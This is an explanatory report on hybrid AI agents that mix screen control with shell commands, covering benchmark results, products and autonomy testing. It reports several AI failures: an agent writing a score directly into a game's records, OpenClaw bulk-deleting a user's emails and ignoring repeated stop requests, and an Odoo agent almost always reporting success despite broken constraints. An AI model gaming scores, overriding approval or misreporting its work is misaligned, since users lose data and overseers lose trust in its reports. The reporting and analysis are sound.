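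The lead came mostly from office programs, where CoAct-1 scored 64.8% and Agent S2.5 54.2%. The two tied on operating-system tasks, and CoAct-1 was slightly worse in the group that combines the image editor GIMP with the code editor VS Code. Song and colleagues also ran their system with one worker at a time:

| Tasks | Programmer only | GUI Operator only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
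| Several applications | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| Browser, email and video | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| GIMP and VS Code | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Operating system | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| All tasks | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |
| Average steps | 1.14 | 11.20 | 10.15 |

Adding code to the GUI Operator raised the overall score by 10 points and the office score by 21. With code, the agent completed one fewer of the 24 operating-system tasks.

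Code accounts for less of the saving in steps. CoAct-1 averaged 10.15 steps per solved task, compared with 15.22 for GTA-1, a leading screen-based system. But CoAct-1 needed only 11.20 steps without its Programmer, so most of the difference probably comes from other parts of the design. That second comparison may understate how many steps code saves, since the full system also solved more tasks, and the extra tasks may have needed more steps.

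The choice of Orchestrator mattered more than the addition of code. When Song and colleagues replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini in that role and left the workers unchanged, the score fell from 60.8% to 43.4%. That is lower than the GUI Operator's score without code, so a hybrid agent with a weak planner can do worse than a screen agent. The experiment doesn't show whether o4-mini chose the wrong worker or divided the tasks badly.

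*CUA-Master* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 86.3% on OSWorld-Verified with the screen alone, far above CoAct-1's score. Code may have helped CoAct-1 so much partly because the GUI agents of 2025 were poor at clicking. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gained almost nothing from an added command line.

### One model that learns to switch

Newer hybrid agents often do without a separate planner. Qwen-UI-Agent, from Alibaba, and CUA-Master, from a group of universities and companies, each train one model to produce both clicks and commands. Their published action lists are similar:

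| Type of action | Qwen-UI-Agent | CUA-Master |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | Click, double-click, long press, drag | Click, double-click, triple-click, move, drag, scroll, hold or release a button |
| Keyboard | Type text | Type text, press keys, hold or release a key |
| Code | `cli_command` | `shell.exec` |
| Predefined functions | `api_call` | `tool.call` |
| Other | Open an app, press a system button, wait, ask the user, end the task | Wait, end the task |

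When Qwen-UI-Agent issues a command, the harness runs it in the background, without a terminal window. The model then receives the command's result and a new screenshot. Some verifiers score a task by inspecting the terminal's history, so the harness adds the background commands to it. Otherwise these verifiers could fail an agent that had run the right command.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes training in several stages. The developers first train separate expert models on phone, desktop and web tasks, then merge these models into one. A round of reinforcement learning then scores individual actions and penalizes pointless repetition. The last round uses about 10,000 tasks. The model attempts whole tasks and receives 1 if the verifier accepts the final state and 0 if it doesn't.

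Training a model on clicks can weaken its programming, which a hybrid agent also needs. The developers therefore added general problems to the training, including coding, that the starting model could already solve. The finished agent scored 50.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 41.1% for the starting model. Four other specialised GUI models scored between 0% and 9%. They started from different models, so their scores don't show how much programming ability they lost in training.

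Commands made up 40.7% of Qwen-UI-Agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0, and they appeared in more than 90% of the tasks on both. The agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified and fully completed 13.9% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0. The developers don't report a run without commands, so it is unclear how much of either score depends on them.

Before the final round of training, the model favoured shell commands and often stopped as soon as it had made the last change. Afterwards, it more often made a change with a command and then looked at the result on the screen. The share of runs with this pattern rose from 40.2% to 52.4%, although the model wasn't explicitly rewarded for its choice of interface. In one task, the earlier model read receipts through text recognition and recorded a "Cash Out" as income. The later model opened the images, entered the amount as an expense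 and read the spreadsheet back to check it.

An agent can also combine the two interfaces more closely by writing code that operates the screen. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a task in which the agent had to score at least 100 in a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The obstacles keep moving while the model thinks, so clicking one jump at a time is too slow. The agent instead wrote a small program that read the screen and pressed the keys, and it corrected the program after each failed attempt. When the game switched to night mode, which reversed light and dark, the program stopped detecting obstacles until the agent rewrote that part. The agent eventually scored 156 by playing the game, unlike the agent that wrote a score directly into a game's records.

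CUA-Master learned largely from software tutorials. Its developers collected videos from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili and used a model to convert them into sequences of actions. If the person in the video runs a command in a terminal, the sequence contains one `shell.exec` action instead of the keystrokes. The developers also broke these sequences into reusable operations and combined them into new tasks for agents to attempt. When an attempt fails or wastes steps, the system restores an earlier snapshot and the agent tries again with feedback. Only the most efficient successful version goes into the training data.

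The model was trained this way on about 115,000 tasks, then with reinforcement learning on another 12,000. It has 27 billion parameters, which is small compared with most competing models.

### Tasks that need both

OSWorld's tasks are mostly short, and a strong agent can do most of them through either interface. WeaveBench, which Li, Zhou and colleagues released in 2026, has 114 longer tasks designed for agents with both interfaces. They include building web pages, computer-aided design, data analysis and games.

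*CUA-Master* reports that its model scored 6.6 out of 100 on WeaveBench with the screen alone, 11.5 with commands alone and 43.9 with both. This is more than an agent could gain by picking the better interface for each task. The better of the two scores on a task can't exceed their sum, so an agent that always picked the better interface would average at most 6.6 + 11.5 = 18.1. The other 25.8 points most likely come from using both interfaces within the same task.

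CoAct-1's results don't support such a strong conclusion. Its two workers scored 35.7% and 50.7% separately, which add up to 86.4%, so choosing the right worker for each task alone could have reached 60.8%.

However, the CUA-Master figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The model had trained with both kinds of action, and the developers apparently removed one only for the test. An agent trained for the screen alone might have learned to work around the missing commands. WeaveBench's tasks were also chosen for mixed work. On Agents' Last Exam, a broader set of difficult professional tasks, the pass rate rose from 5.9% with the screen alone to 25.0% with both. On OSWorld 2.0, having both cut the number of steps by 43.8%, but the developers describe the score only as competitive.

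A high score for screen use does not guarantee a high score on mixed work, as the same paper's tests of other models show:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, screen only | WeaveBench, both |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen-CUA | 84.0 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 50.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 81.2 | 14.1 |
| CUA-Master | 80.2 | 43.9 |
| UI-Mate-27B | 77.6 | 18.3 |

Qwen-3.8-27B and CUA-Master are the same size and score within a point of each other on OSWorld-Verified, but CUA-Master scores three times as high on WeaveBench. Training on mixed tasks is a plausible reason. CUA-Master's developers ran these tests, so an independent repeat would be useful. CUA-Master did much better on web pages (58.4) than on design (26.3) or CAD (25.9), where more of the work is visual.

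### Software engineering through an editor

Programming is an extreme case, because almost everything an agent has to produce is text. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tests GUI agents in VS Code on 15 kinds of software work, including fixing bugs in existing projects, copying a web page from a picture, proving theorems and changing the editor's settings. The agents could click and type anywhere in the editor, including in its debugger and other tools.

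The agents averaged 22.9% with the screen alone and 50.7% when they could also read and edit files and run Bash commands directly. With that access, they often came close to agents built specifically for programming. Giving them more of the editor's tools as text functions raised the scores again.

Both versions of the agent wrote code, so the chance to program doesn't explain the gap. The screen version had to type its code into the right place in the editor and read the result from a screenshot. This makes the experiment unusually good evidence that the interface can limit a model's performance even when the model knows how to do the work.

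The study varied how agents received screenshots as well as which actions they could take. The screen-only agents received a new screenshot every turn, while the agents with file and shell access got one only when they asked. Some of the gain may come from having fewer images to process. The study also predates the GUI agents of mid-2026, which click much more accurately, so the gap may now be smaller.

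Aggarwal and Welleck attribute the poor results partly to grounding errors and partly to the agents' failure to use the tools they had. The agents often ignored editor features that would have made a task trivial. Adding an action is evidently not enough if the model hasn't learned when to use it.

### Where mixing goes wrong

Hybrid agents can lose track of changes they make with a script, because an open window doesn't show those changes and may overwrite them. Qwen-UI-Agent had a version of this problem in a task that required a chart. Before the last round of training, it created the chart with a script, ran a second script that counted the charts in the file, and stopped, even though the chart had no data in it. After the training, it reopened the file and found that a leftover copy of the application would overwrite the chart. It closed that copy, then checked that the full chart appeared.

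*OS-SYMPHONY* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats such mismatches as a separate type of error. In this system, a Coder edits files and a planner compares the Coder's account of its work with what the screen shows. If the two disagree, or the Coder fails, the agent redoes the subtask with clicks. This check catches only visible errors, so it would miss a formula that points to the wrong column but currently gives the right number.

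Agents may also choose the slower interface out of habit. In one task, though, Qwen-UI-Agent had to find a particular city among many photos, and instead of clicking through them one by one, it used a script to combine them into one picture and looked at that. Its final round of training didn't specifically reward saving steps, because a slow success and a fast one both earned a reward of 1. CUA-Master's training data does favour efficiency, since its developers kept only the shortest successful attempts.

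The quickest method isn't always the cheapest once mistakes count. Suppose that a method takes c seconds and leaves an unnoticed error with probability u, and that finding and repairing the error later takes L seconds. The expected cost is:

cost = c + uL

In an invented example, a script takes 5 seconds and leaves an error 8% of the time, while running the script and then checking the screen takes 20 seconds and leaves an error 2% of the time. The check is worthwhile if L, the time lost to an error, is more than 250 seconds. Most errors in a file that someone else will use probably take longer than that to fix.

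Switching between code and the screen also adds work. An agent that moves from the screen to a script has to find the file open in the window and make sure the latest changes are saved. When it moves back, it may have to reload the document. If it gives up on one method halfway through, it has to work out what is already done, or it may add the same rows twice. In CoAct-1, the summary can leave out some of this information. These problems may partly explain why MiniMax M3, which switched often, did badly on OSWorld 2.0.

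### How many kinds of action?

One response to these problems is to keep the action space small. Yang and colleagues argue that functions made for particular programs, such as those offered through MCP, often don't carry over to niche or proprietary software. Their system, OS-Symphony, relies on mouse and keyboard actions along with a general-purpose Coder.

When OS-Symphony gets stuck in an unfamiliar program, it looks for a tutorial instead of a special function. A separate agent searches for one in a browser, where it can only click, type, scroll, and report success or failure. This agent reads pages as images, so it can understand guides that depend on screenshots. It returns a list of steps, which the main agent carries out with its usual actions.

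OS-Symphony scored 65.8% on OSWorld with GPT-5, about two points more than the best competing system in its comparison and five more than CoAct-1. Its results table lists CoAct-1 as running on GPT-5, but Song and colleagues ran it on the older o3 and o4-mini, so better models could explain the five-point gap. The score alone also doesn't show that a small action set helps, because OS-Symphony added a new memory system too.

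Qwen-UI-Agent provides more direct evidence that rare actions are a problem. Common actions, such as clicking and typing, made up 80.1% of its training data and earned 88.3% of the possible reward. Rare actions, such as long-pressing or asking the user a question, earned only 71.5%, and the model sometimes clicked when it should have used one of them. When the developers doubled the share of rare actions in the data to about 40%, the reward for those actions rose to 77.9%, while the reward for common actions rose to 92.3%.

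This is a good reason not to add many specialised actions, but a much weaker reason not to use code. A shell is a single action that is already familiar to models from training, and it works with any program whose files or settings the agent can reach. Commands prepared for one application break more easily, as Zhou and colleagues found with the skill layer.

Both Qwen-UI-Agent and CUA-Master compromise by putting all predefined functions behind one action, `api_call` or `tool.call`. This keeps the list of actions short, but the model still has to identify which functions exist and when one of them is better than a command or a click.

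## Are general-purpose agents converging on code?

Several of the best-known agents for everyday work began as programming tools. Some developers and investors have concluded that every agent will eventually be a coding agent. This prediction can mean at least four things:

- Companies build general-purpose agents on the harness of a coding agent.
- Agents do most of their work by running code.
- Training a model on code makes it better at other kinds of agent work.
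- Software makers are adding commands and APIs so that agents can avoid the screen.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a company could use a coding agent's harness to run a model that spends most of its time clicking.

### Products that grew out of coding agents

Anthropic's path is the simplest. Barry Zhang, an employee, built a prototype in 2025 to show that Claude Code could work as a general-purpose agent. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying the idea came naturally once his team saw that "bash + filesystem were all we needed". (Bash is a widely used shell.) Anthropic had noticed many people using Claude Code for emails and to-do lists, and in January 2026 it released Claude Cowork for general office work. The next day, the venture investor Davis Treybig described Cowork as a richer visual interface on top of Claude Code.

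OpenAI followed a similar path with Codex. When it released a desktop app for Codex in February 2026, it argued that because "everything is controlled by code", an agent that gets better at code gets better at all kinds of knowledge work. Willison called Codex "a general agent harness disguised as a tool for programmers". By July, OpenAI also offered ChatGPT Work, whose desktop version he describes as Codex with a less intimidating appearance. On a phone, ChatGPT Work is instead the container in which ChatGPT already ran code, now with internet access.

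In May 2026, Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that connects to Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other Google applications. According to Google, Spark runs on a Gemini model and Antigravity, Google's family of coding tools. Willison guessed that Spark uses the program inside Antigravity's command-line agent, but he could not tell why Google mentioned Antigravity.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. When Willison asked his copy what tools it had, these included tools for reading, writing and editing files, running shell commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. Most of these are a coding agent's tools, but the browser tool can also take screenshots and act on the page.

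Agents built around a terminal became hybrids by gaining browsers, but OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent did so by adding a terminal to a screen agent. Its developers explain in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that they combined Operator, which worked through the screen, with Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. The resulting agent had a text browser, a visual browser, a terminal and connections to APIs.

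There is good evidence that general assistants from the leading companies now often use a harness that comes from a coding agent. The evidence is much weaker for business automation. For *Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?* (2026), Serafini, Amble and Zhou of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) interviewed companies that use screen agents for routine office processes. They found that almost nobody used consumer products such as Claude or ChatGPT's agent mode for this. Companies either built their own harness around a model's computer-use API, with a virtual machine or browser and software for checking results and retrying failures, or bought such a system from a vendor.

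Treybig predicted that sandboxes would become standard, since every agent that writes code needs a safe place to run it. Gemini Spark does run each task in a fresh virtual machine. But this is weak evidence for his larger thesis, because an agent that uses a graphical interface also needs a computer to work on.

### What the advocates count as code

Treybig predicts that "all agents will become coding agents". Some of his reasons, such as replacing many tool calls with one loop and keeping data out of the model's context, are familiar from the CodeAct experiments and Anthropic's examples. He adds that code can handle requests nobody planned for. For instance, ChatGPT once had special tools for zooming and panning around an uploaded picture, but it now writes image-processing code, which can do the same and much more.

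He makes a similar argument about connecting to other software. Developers cannot build every connection users might want, but an agent can write one when it needs it. Adobe Premiere and the design program Solidworks are closed products with limited support for extensions, but both have scripting languages an agent can use.

These are good reasons to give every agent a way to run code, but weaker reasons to expect agents to work mainly in code. Treybig writes that having code as a fallback almost always improves an agent, but an agent may use a fallback only occasionally. He invests in start-ups and invites founders who are building such systems to contact him, so he has an interest in the idea catching on.

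Treybig also defines code very broadly. He includes "browser use" and "computer use" among the things an agent can do by writing code. By that standard, a PyAutoGUI click is code, and GPT-5.5 acted entirely through code on OSWorld 2.0. If every developer started writing clicks in Python, his prediction would come true without any change in how agents use applications.

Other advocates make a narrower claim. Zhang's remark about Bash and a filesystem describes an agent that works without the screen. In *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress* (Interconnects, September 2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that coding agents would come to do far more than write code, but he did not discuss screen control. His main example outside programming is an agent that searches his own articles and interviews for useful references. Those are text files, so the agent would gain little from using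 a screen.

OpenAI's premise that code controls everything is true in a sense, but it does not help an agent much. Every button in an accounting program runs code, yet an agent may still have to click the button if the program's maker offers no API or scripting language.

### How much of the work runs as code

Whether agents favor code on benchmarks depends on the model. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 relied mostly on code, while Claude Opus 4.7 used the screen about as much as code.

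Products can differ from benchmarks because people use them with their own applications. In one of Willison's tests, he used his phone to ask Claude Code to play a song in Apple's Music app. It wrote a short program in AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications, to search the library and play the first match. The request did not involve programming, but Music accepts scripts, so the agent did not need to find a play button.

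Business automation shows how hard it can be to say which interface did the work. Serafini and colleagues repeatedly came across the following arrangement:

1. An agent carries out a workflow once, usually by operating the application's interface.
2. The system saves what the agent did as ordinary code.
3. Later runs execute that code without calling the model.
4. If something breaks, for instance because a website has changed its layout, the model returns to diagnose the fault and repair the code.

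Suppose that the first run costs a, each run of the saved code costs b, and a fraction q of runs break and cost r to repair. Over N runs, the average cost is:

average cost = a/N + b + qr

In an invented example, the first run of a workflow costs $1, the saved code costs 1 cent per run, and 1% of 1,000 runs need a $3 repair, so the average cost is about 4 cents per run. The model is used only for the first run and about ten repairs, and code does the rest. But if the workflow is a form on a website, the code probably still fills in the fields and presses the buttons. Almost all of this work is then code if we count by what executes the steps, but graphical interface use if we count by where they take effect.

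There is a strong financial reason to reuse saved code. Serafini and colleagues estimate that a screen agent costs $6 to $8 an hour, compared with about $10 for an outsourced worker in India, and conclude that the two roughly break even. They also report that an agent can take eight to ten minutes on a task that a person finishes in two or three. If their hourly figure refers to running time, an agent would need about 2.7 to 5 hours to do an hour of a person's work, at a cost of roughly $16 to $40. In that case, the agent would need saved code to be cheaper than the outsourced worker. The newest models are considerably faster, so this argument is weaker for short tasks.

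One company in the interviews collects retail data through 15 to 20 million automated interactions with web portals each month. It relies on handwritten programs and uses agents to repair them when a portal changes. The figure shows how much work still goes through websites built for people, but gives little indication of how many of those interactions an agent performed.

### Whether training on code carries over

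The claim that training on code improves other agent skills has prominent supporters but little direct evidence. Lambert calls coding perhaps the last general domain where most people can still see frontier models steadily improving. OpenAI's statement about Codex links better coding to better performance in all knowledge work. Neither reports an experiment that separates the effect of training on code from other changes between models.

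Some of Lambert's own observations fit other explanations better. He found large differences between Claude Code and two other coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, although all three could run the same Claude 4 Sonnet model. Since the model was the same, the differences must have come from the harness or the product around it, not from the model's training.

He also cites OpenAI's result at the 2025 world finals of a university programming contest. GPT-5 solved 11 problems and an experimental model solved the remaining one, although OpenAI had not trained either specifically for the contest. The result suggests that broad training can produce excellent programmers, but it does not show that programming practice produces better agents for other work.

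To test properly whether programming skill carries over to tasks without a terminal, researchers would train one copy of a model on programming and another on an equal amount of different agent work, then give both copies such tasks. If the first copy did as well as the second, the skill would have carried over. The results for hybrid agents suggest that it carries over only partly, since practice on mixed tasks probably explains much of CUA-Master's lead over Qwen-3.8-27B on WeaveBench.

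Spending by AI companies also suggests that coding skill is not enough. According to Serafini and colleagues, laboratories and start-ups spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a year on environments where models practise using computers. Companies would have less reason to pay for these if coding practice gave their models the same skills.

General habits may still carry over. A model that has learned to plan, read an error and try again while programming could plausibly do the same while filling in a form, but for now this is a guess.

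### Software makers have mixed incentives

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, predicts in *Among the Agents* (Hyperdimensional, early 2026) that agents will make a polished graphical interface less important to software's value and a fast, reliable API more important. He also expects some companies to obstruct agents for years, because giving them easy access could make a distinctive product interchangeable with its competitors.

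OpenAI's experience with websites fits both predictions. a16z interviewed Ari Weinstein and James Sun, who lead OpenAI's computer-use products, in October 2026; the interview is available in Chinese as Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026). Sun said that agents are a problem for publishers and other ad-funded sites because ads shown to agents mostly earn no real revenue. Other sites welcome agents, and some are adopting WebMCP, a standard that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. OpenAI has added WebMCP support to the browser in its app.

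WebMCP keeps the graphical interface, and the user and the agent both work on the same website. In Sun's example, an agent does the tedious part of booking a trip, the user looks through the hotels and flights on the ordinary website, and the agent then completes the purchase.

Older business software is changing much more slowly. Sun described companies with programs that are 15 or 20 years old and have no MCP tools. According to the same interview, much American finance software has no API that can extract data quickly, so an agent has to open the accounts on screen to reconcile them. Some customers write instructions that teach the model to use an old program without changing the program.

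Many of the commands that agents use are also poor evidence that software makers are adapting to agents. AppleScript and the scripting languages in design programs existed long before language models, and outsiders, not the applications' makers, wrote the commands in CLI-Anything. Google has connected Gemini Spark to its own applications, which is clearer evidence, but a company that opens its software to its own agent may not open it to a competitor's.

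Some makers of websites and online services are adding tools for agents. Software makers in general have not yet done so, and those that profit from human attention may never do so.

### The case for keeping the screen

Weinstein and Sun present computer use as almost the reverse of OpenAI's premise for Codex. In the interview, OpenAI's team describes computer use as a general API that a model needs for any task, and says that harder tasks are more likely to require it at some point. Sun gives an example from his own work with "dots", OpenAI agents that each have a computer in the cloud. When a colleague reports a fault, an agent can operate his browser, log in to the error-tracking service Sentry, download the relevant logs and analyse them. Some of this is screen work, and some would be natural to do in code.

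OpenAI also made computer use central to the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The headline of Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, highlights this ability. At a press briefing, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said Astra could do "anything a human can do with a computer without an API", according to Kim (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential*. The introduction to the Chinese transcript attributes nearly the same view to Weinstein and Sun.

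This claim comes from the company that sells the model. If it means that Astra can reliably finish any job, Astra's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 does not support it. Brockman may have meant that the model can now perform all but a few kinds of on-screen operation, which is more plausible. Weinstein described the improvement more modestly, saying that Astra felt slightly more dependable than its predecessor, like the difference between 97% and 99% reliability. This was an impression, but even a difference that small would add up over dozens of steps.

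Some users have been nearly as enthusiastic. *Computer Using AI is Solved* (Furze, 2026) qualifies the verdict in its title with "for the most part" and bases it on a few simple jobs given to Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The companies that Serafini and colleagues interviewed use screen agents mostly for narrow, repeatable procedures, and find them unreliable when the work departs from written instructions. In one example, an agent submits an insurance claim and the portal confirms receipt. Two days later, someone telephones to check a policy number, and the claim stalls because the agent never learns of the call, a problem that a better code or graphical interface would not fix.

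Users may also prefer the screen because they can watch the agent and step in. Weinstein said people sometimes want to see that a task is going well. But Sun pointed out that an agent slow enough to follow is limited in what it can do, since nobody can watch it all day. OpenAI is trying to make its agents faster than expert computer users, which would make watching them impractical. It partly replaces human monitoring with Guardian, a separate model that checks each action for safety and for agreement with the user's written request. A company can decide which kinds of action still need a person's approval.

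An accident with OpenClaw shows why seeing an agent's actions may not be enough to stop them. Summer Yue asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real one was so large that the harness had to compress the earlier conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction to wait. The agent began to delete emails in bulk through shell commands. Yue could see the commands in her chat and told it several times to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer. A GUI agent could have lost the same instruction. It would probably have deleted the emails more slowly, but Yue needed a stop button that did not depend on the model's cooperation.

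### Control by name instead of position

Agents may also keep using graphical applications, but without viewing the screen. Vercel Labs' agent-desktop is a free tool that lets a coding agent operate Mac applications through the accessibility tree. It gives each control a short reference and offers actions such as pressing a button or turning on a switch. By default, these actions don't move the user's pointer. The agent normally calls it through MCP, so each action is a structured tool call.

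This falls between unrestricted programming and clicking on pixels. The agent still has to find the right control, so by the rule used earlier it acts through the screen, even though it may never receive a picture of the screen.

Starry Hope, a technology site, tested agent-desktop with Claude Code on two jobs for which macOS has no command, one of which was giving a new screenshot program permission to record the screen. Claude Code found the program and opened the correct settings page with shell commands, then used agent-desktop to find the program's switch and turn it on. When macOS asked for a password, the agent stopped, as its instructions required, and a person typed it. The agent then started the program, opened the screenshot it had saved and confirmed that other windows were visible in it. Within a few minutes, the agent had used a shell, the accessibility tree and an image, each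 where it was the easiest option.

The other job was to load a browser extension into Safari, then find and fix a planted bug. The extension was supposed to count open tabs but showed one too few. Claude Code corrected one line of code and confirmed the result by reading the number from the extension's pop-up window. The programming was easy, but opening the pop-up took several attempts because Safari's toolbar button offered no "press" action in the accessibility tree and agent-desktop blocks pointer clicks by default. The agent eventually selected the button and pressed the space bar, though one attempt opened the wrong menu. In an earlier run, it had found the same extension in the Edit menu, which was simpler.

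A command can be missing on purpose. Apple's command-line tool can reset an application's permission to record the screen but cannot grant it, because macOS requires a person to make that decision. An agent that can operate the settings window can get closer to granting the permission than a script can. In this test, the agent still needed a password, and agent-desktop could not type into the password field.

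Serafini and colleagues report that some companies already use the accessibility tree instead of screenshots to reduce delays, and that OpenAI's computer-use system adds accessibility data where it is available. GPT-5.4's results in *Hybrid Computer Use* suggest that much desktop work does not require screenshots, though incomplete trees will limit this approach.

### What people use coding agents for

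If coding agents are becoming general agents, people should be using them for work other than programming. There are plenty of examples of this but few useful statistics. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month, but did not say how much of their work was programming. OpenClaw collected 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than three months, but stars measure interest rather than use.

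Ball gives one of the most detailed personal accounts. In a single month, he used coding agents to send and track invoices, gather and analyse proposed state laws on AI, and collect data on manufacturing policy. He also built games, simulations, a blog, a model that predicts American corn yields, and agents that trade or watch markets. About nine of the twelve kinds of project he names are software or machine-learning work, though they serve purposes outside the software industry. Ball learned to code when he was young, so his month may not be typical of other users.

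His account suggests that usage figures would need to separate tasks in which any code is only a means, such as sending an invoice, from tasks in which the software is the result, such as building a game. A company could count both kinds from its records, along with the share of each done through commands, structured tools and the screen. Without such figures, we cannot tell whether people mostly use coding agents to do office work or to write small programs they could not have written themselves.

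## Is coding ability a good measure of autonomy?

Programming tests play a large part in judging how much an AI system could do on its own, although nobody has good figures for how much office work people give to coding agents. The tests can be informative in two ways. If the dangerous work is itself programming, such as breaking into a computer system, they measure the dangerous ability fairly directly. Assessors may also use programming as a proxy, assuming that a model that can handle long programming jobs can handle other long jobs too, but that assumption needs separate evidence.

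### How programming became the usual test

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they would test for, including autonomy, and what safeguards those abilities would require. Anthropic's early tests included exploiting a flaw in a web application and fine-tuning a language model, since a model might need such skills to copy itself and keep running without permission. OpenAI tested autonomy largely with software and machine-learning problems. An agent can do nearly all of this work from a terminal.

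METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reduced each model's results on software tasks to a single number, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated it after timing experts on machine-learning research problems, a broader set of software problems and 66 shorter tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

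METR tends to prioritise evaluations that help assess autonomy-related risks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But it warns that a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can do any intellectual task a newcomer could do in two hours. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports much lower performance on "messier", less structured tasks. METR later found that scores also drop substantially when assessors judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

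### What companies test now

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes Anthropic's tests of that model, is dated one day earlier and concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model has not met the threshold.

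The autonomy chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, an internal test called CoBench, other measures of how much the model speeds up AI research, and outside testing by METR. Anthropic concluded that the model remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers.

No heading in that chapter suggests a task that needs a screen. OSWorld 2.0 appears about 150 pages later, in a chapter on general capabilities that also includes Terminal-Bench 4.0. The chapter on agentic safety covers malicious computer use and attacks on agents that operate a desktop or browser. Anthropic therefore measures how well its models use a screen and whether people could misuse that ability, but apparently doesn't count that ability towards autonomy.

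OpenAI has made autonomy part of a cybersecurity threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level because, given suitable tools, it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework behind this threshold.

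Leaving graphical interfaces out of both thresholds is defensible. People work mostly in code when they do AI research or look for software flaws, and a company that wants agents to speed up its own research can build any command the agents lack. But a model's result on either threshold is weak evidence of how well it could keep a company's accounts or deal with an insurer's website.

### Using code without depending on programming skill

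Agents often act through code, but their programming skill doesn't necessarily limit what they can achieve. To cancel a customer's order, an agent might send one request to the shop's API, and a much better programmer would send the same one. The hard part is finding the right order and deciding whether the shop's rules allow the customer to cancel. Conversely, an agent that does nearly everything by clicking may fail a long job because it can't write one difficult spreadsheet formula.

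Real models rarely differ only in how well they program, so it is hard to tell how much programming skill limits an agent. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5.4 with prepared commands, but neither model could do the work by writing its own programs. Much of the gain therefore probably came from better planning or better use of the instructions.

Some evidence suggests that training on code improves a model's general reasoning. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) cites an experiment by Aryabumi and colleagues in which adding code to a model's training data improved its natural-language reasoning results by up to 8.2% in relative terms. This supports some transfer from coding to other tasks, but answering reasoning questions is very different from completing an office job.

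### A coding agent in business software

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, of the company Agentic Labs, tested that carry-over more directly in April 2026. They created a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to record sales, stock, purchases and staff. Their agent, which ran on either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 (both released in 2025), had only a Bash tool, a database login and basic examples of five kinds of record. Without full documentation, it had to explore the system by running code.

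In one task, a customer wanted 40 office chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another wanted 30 within ten days for at most $9,000. The agent had to allocate the chairs in stock, arrange for the rest to be made, keep costs low and maintain a gross margin of at least 25% without raising the list price. Both budgets allowed at most $300 per chair, so each chair could cost the company no more than $225. After each run, a program compared the database with the correct final state to check whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked the records properly and followed the company's rules.

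On ten easy tasks, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier, Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. Harder versions added decisions and constraints. At medium difficulty, the agent found plans that worked but cost more than necessary. On the hardest tasks, it stopped meeting the constraints.

Some of the failures had little to do with whether the code ran:

- A policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. The agent wrote a filter that looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in suppliers' names, although each record had a field for the country.
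- The agent had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It decided that they must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge that didn't exist, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away.
- A rule required employees' days off to be consecutive. The agent ignored it and produced a schedule with gaps.

The agent almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it received. Odoo returns an error for a misspelled field name but not for an order from the wrong supplier. They suggest that training on code has taught agents to treat a task as complete once the script runs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The agent could also have checked its work against the written rules before it stopped.

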